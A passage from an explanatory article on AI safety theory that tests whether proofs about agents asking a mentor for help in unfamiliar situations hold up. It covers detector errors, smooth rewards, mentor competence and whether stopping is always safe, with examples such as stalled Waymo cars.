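The list of world models must include the true model as well as models that can detect the event. Cohen and Hutter can make the list long enough to include every world that a computer program could simulate, but then updating the weights is no longer practical. Their performance results also don't limit how long the agent may take to match the mentor. The proofs by Plaut and colleagues need a measure of similarity, which Cohen and Hutter's do not, but they avoid the long list of world models and give explicit rates.

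### Do the assumptions hold?

Experiments on detectors mainly call into question the assumption that an agent can measure similarity perfectly. The proofs by Plaut and colleagues require the agent to tell how far the current situation is from the nearest recorded one, though it does not have to know how to describe a situation in numbers. The distance must also reflect danger, which a distance based on camera images does not do for clear ice. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that can decline to make a prediction, similarly points out that if outcomes change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, comparing the old and new input distributions provides no signal for correcting the system.

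Existing detectors also make many mistakes when the inputs do change, as the moon lander and CoinRun tests showed. *SEVI* (2026) trains a network to predict unsafe robot movements. Under changed conditions, the network reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 in one task and 0.74 in another. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard detectors measure a suitable kind of distance.

Even a small, constant rate of missed detections would break the guarantee. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector misses 20% of these, and each miss has a 1% chance of causing an irreparable error. In a million rounds, the detector would miss about 200 unfamiliar situations, and the agent's chance of avoiding an irreparable error would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A longer run would lower this chance further, whereas under the guarantee the extra risk approaches zero.

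The assumption that rewards change smoothly is harder to test. The 1% changes that PEDM missed barely reduced the policies' reward, which fits the assumption. But a car with a wheel one centimeter from a cliff edge is safe, and if it moves two centimeters farther, it falls. Plaut points out that this kind of assumption works poorly for close calls like this, where two situations are almost the same but only one ends in irreparable harm. Smoothness can still hold in such cases if L is very large, but the bounds get worse as L grows. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm also has to know L, so designers who underestimate it could let the agent explore where the proof's guarantees don't hold.

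The mentor must be competent because the proofs compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of getting through each round safely, even an agent with zero regret has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and say that if none exists, perhaps the application should be avoided. They also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, which was not the case for the Waymo cars that waited for remote workers during the San Francisco power outage.

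Finally, Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is safe in every situation. The stalled cars that blocked emergency services are evidence that stopping is not always safe. A designer may find a better fallback, such as pulling over, but would have to know that it remains safe in unforeseen situations. If abstaining could also cause unlimited harm, the agent would once again have two options with unknown consequences, and the proof would no longer apply.
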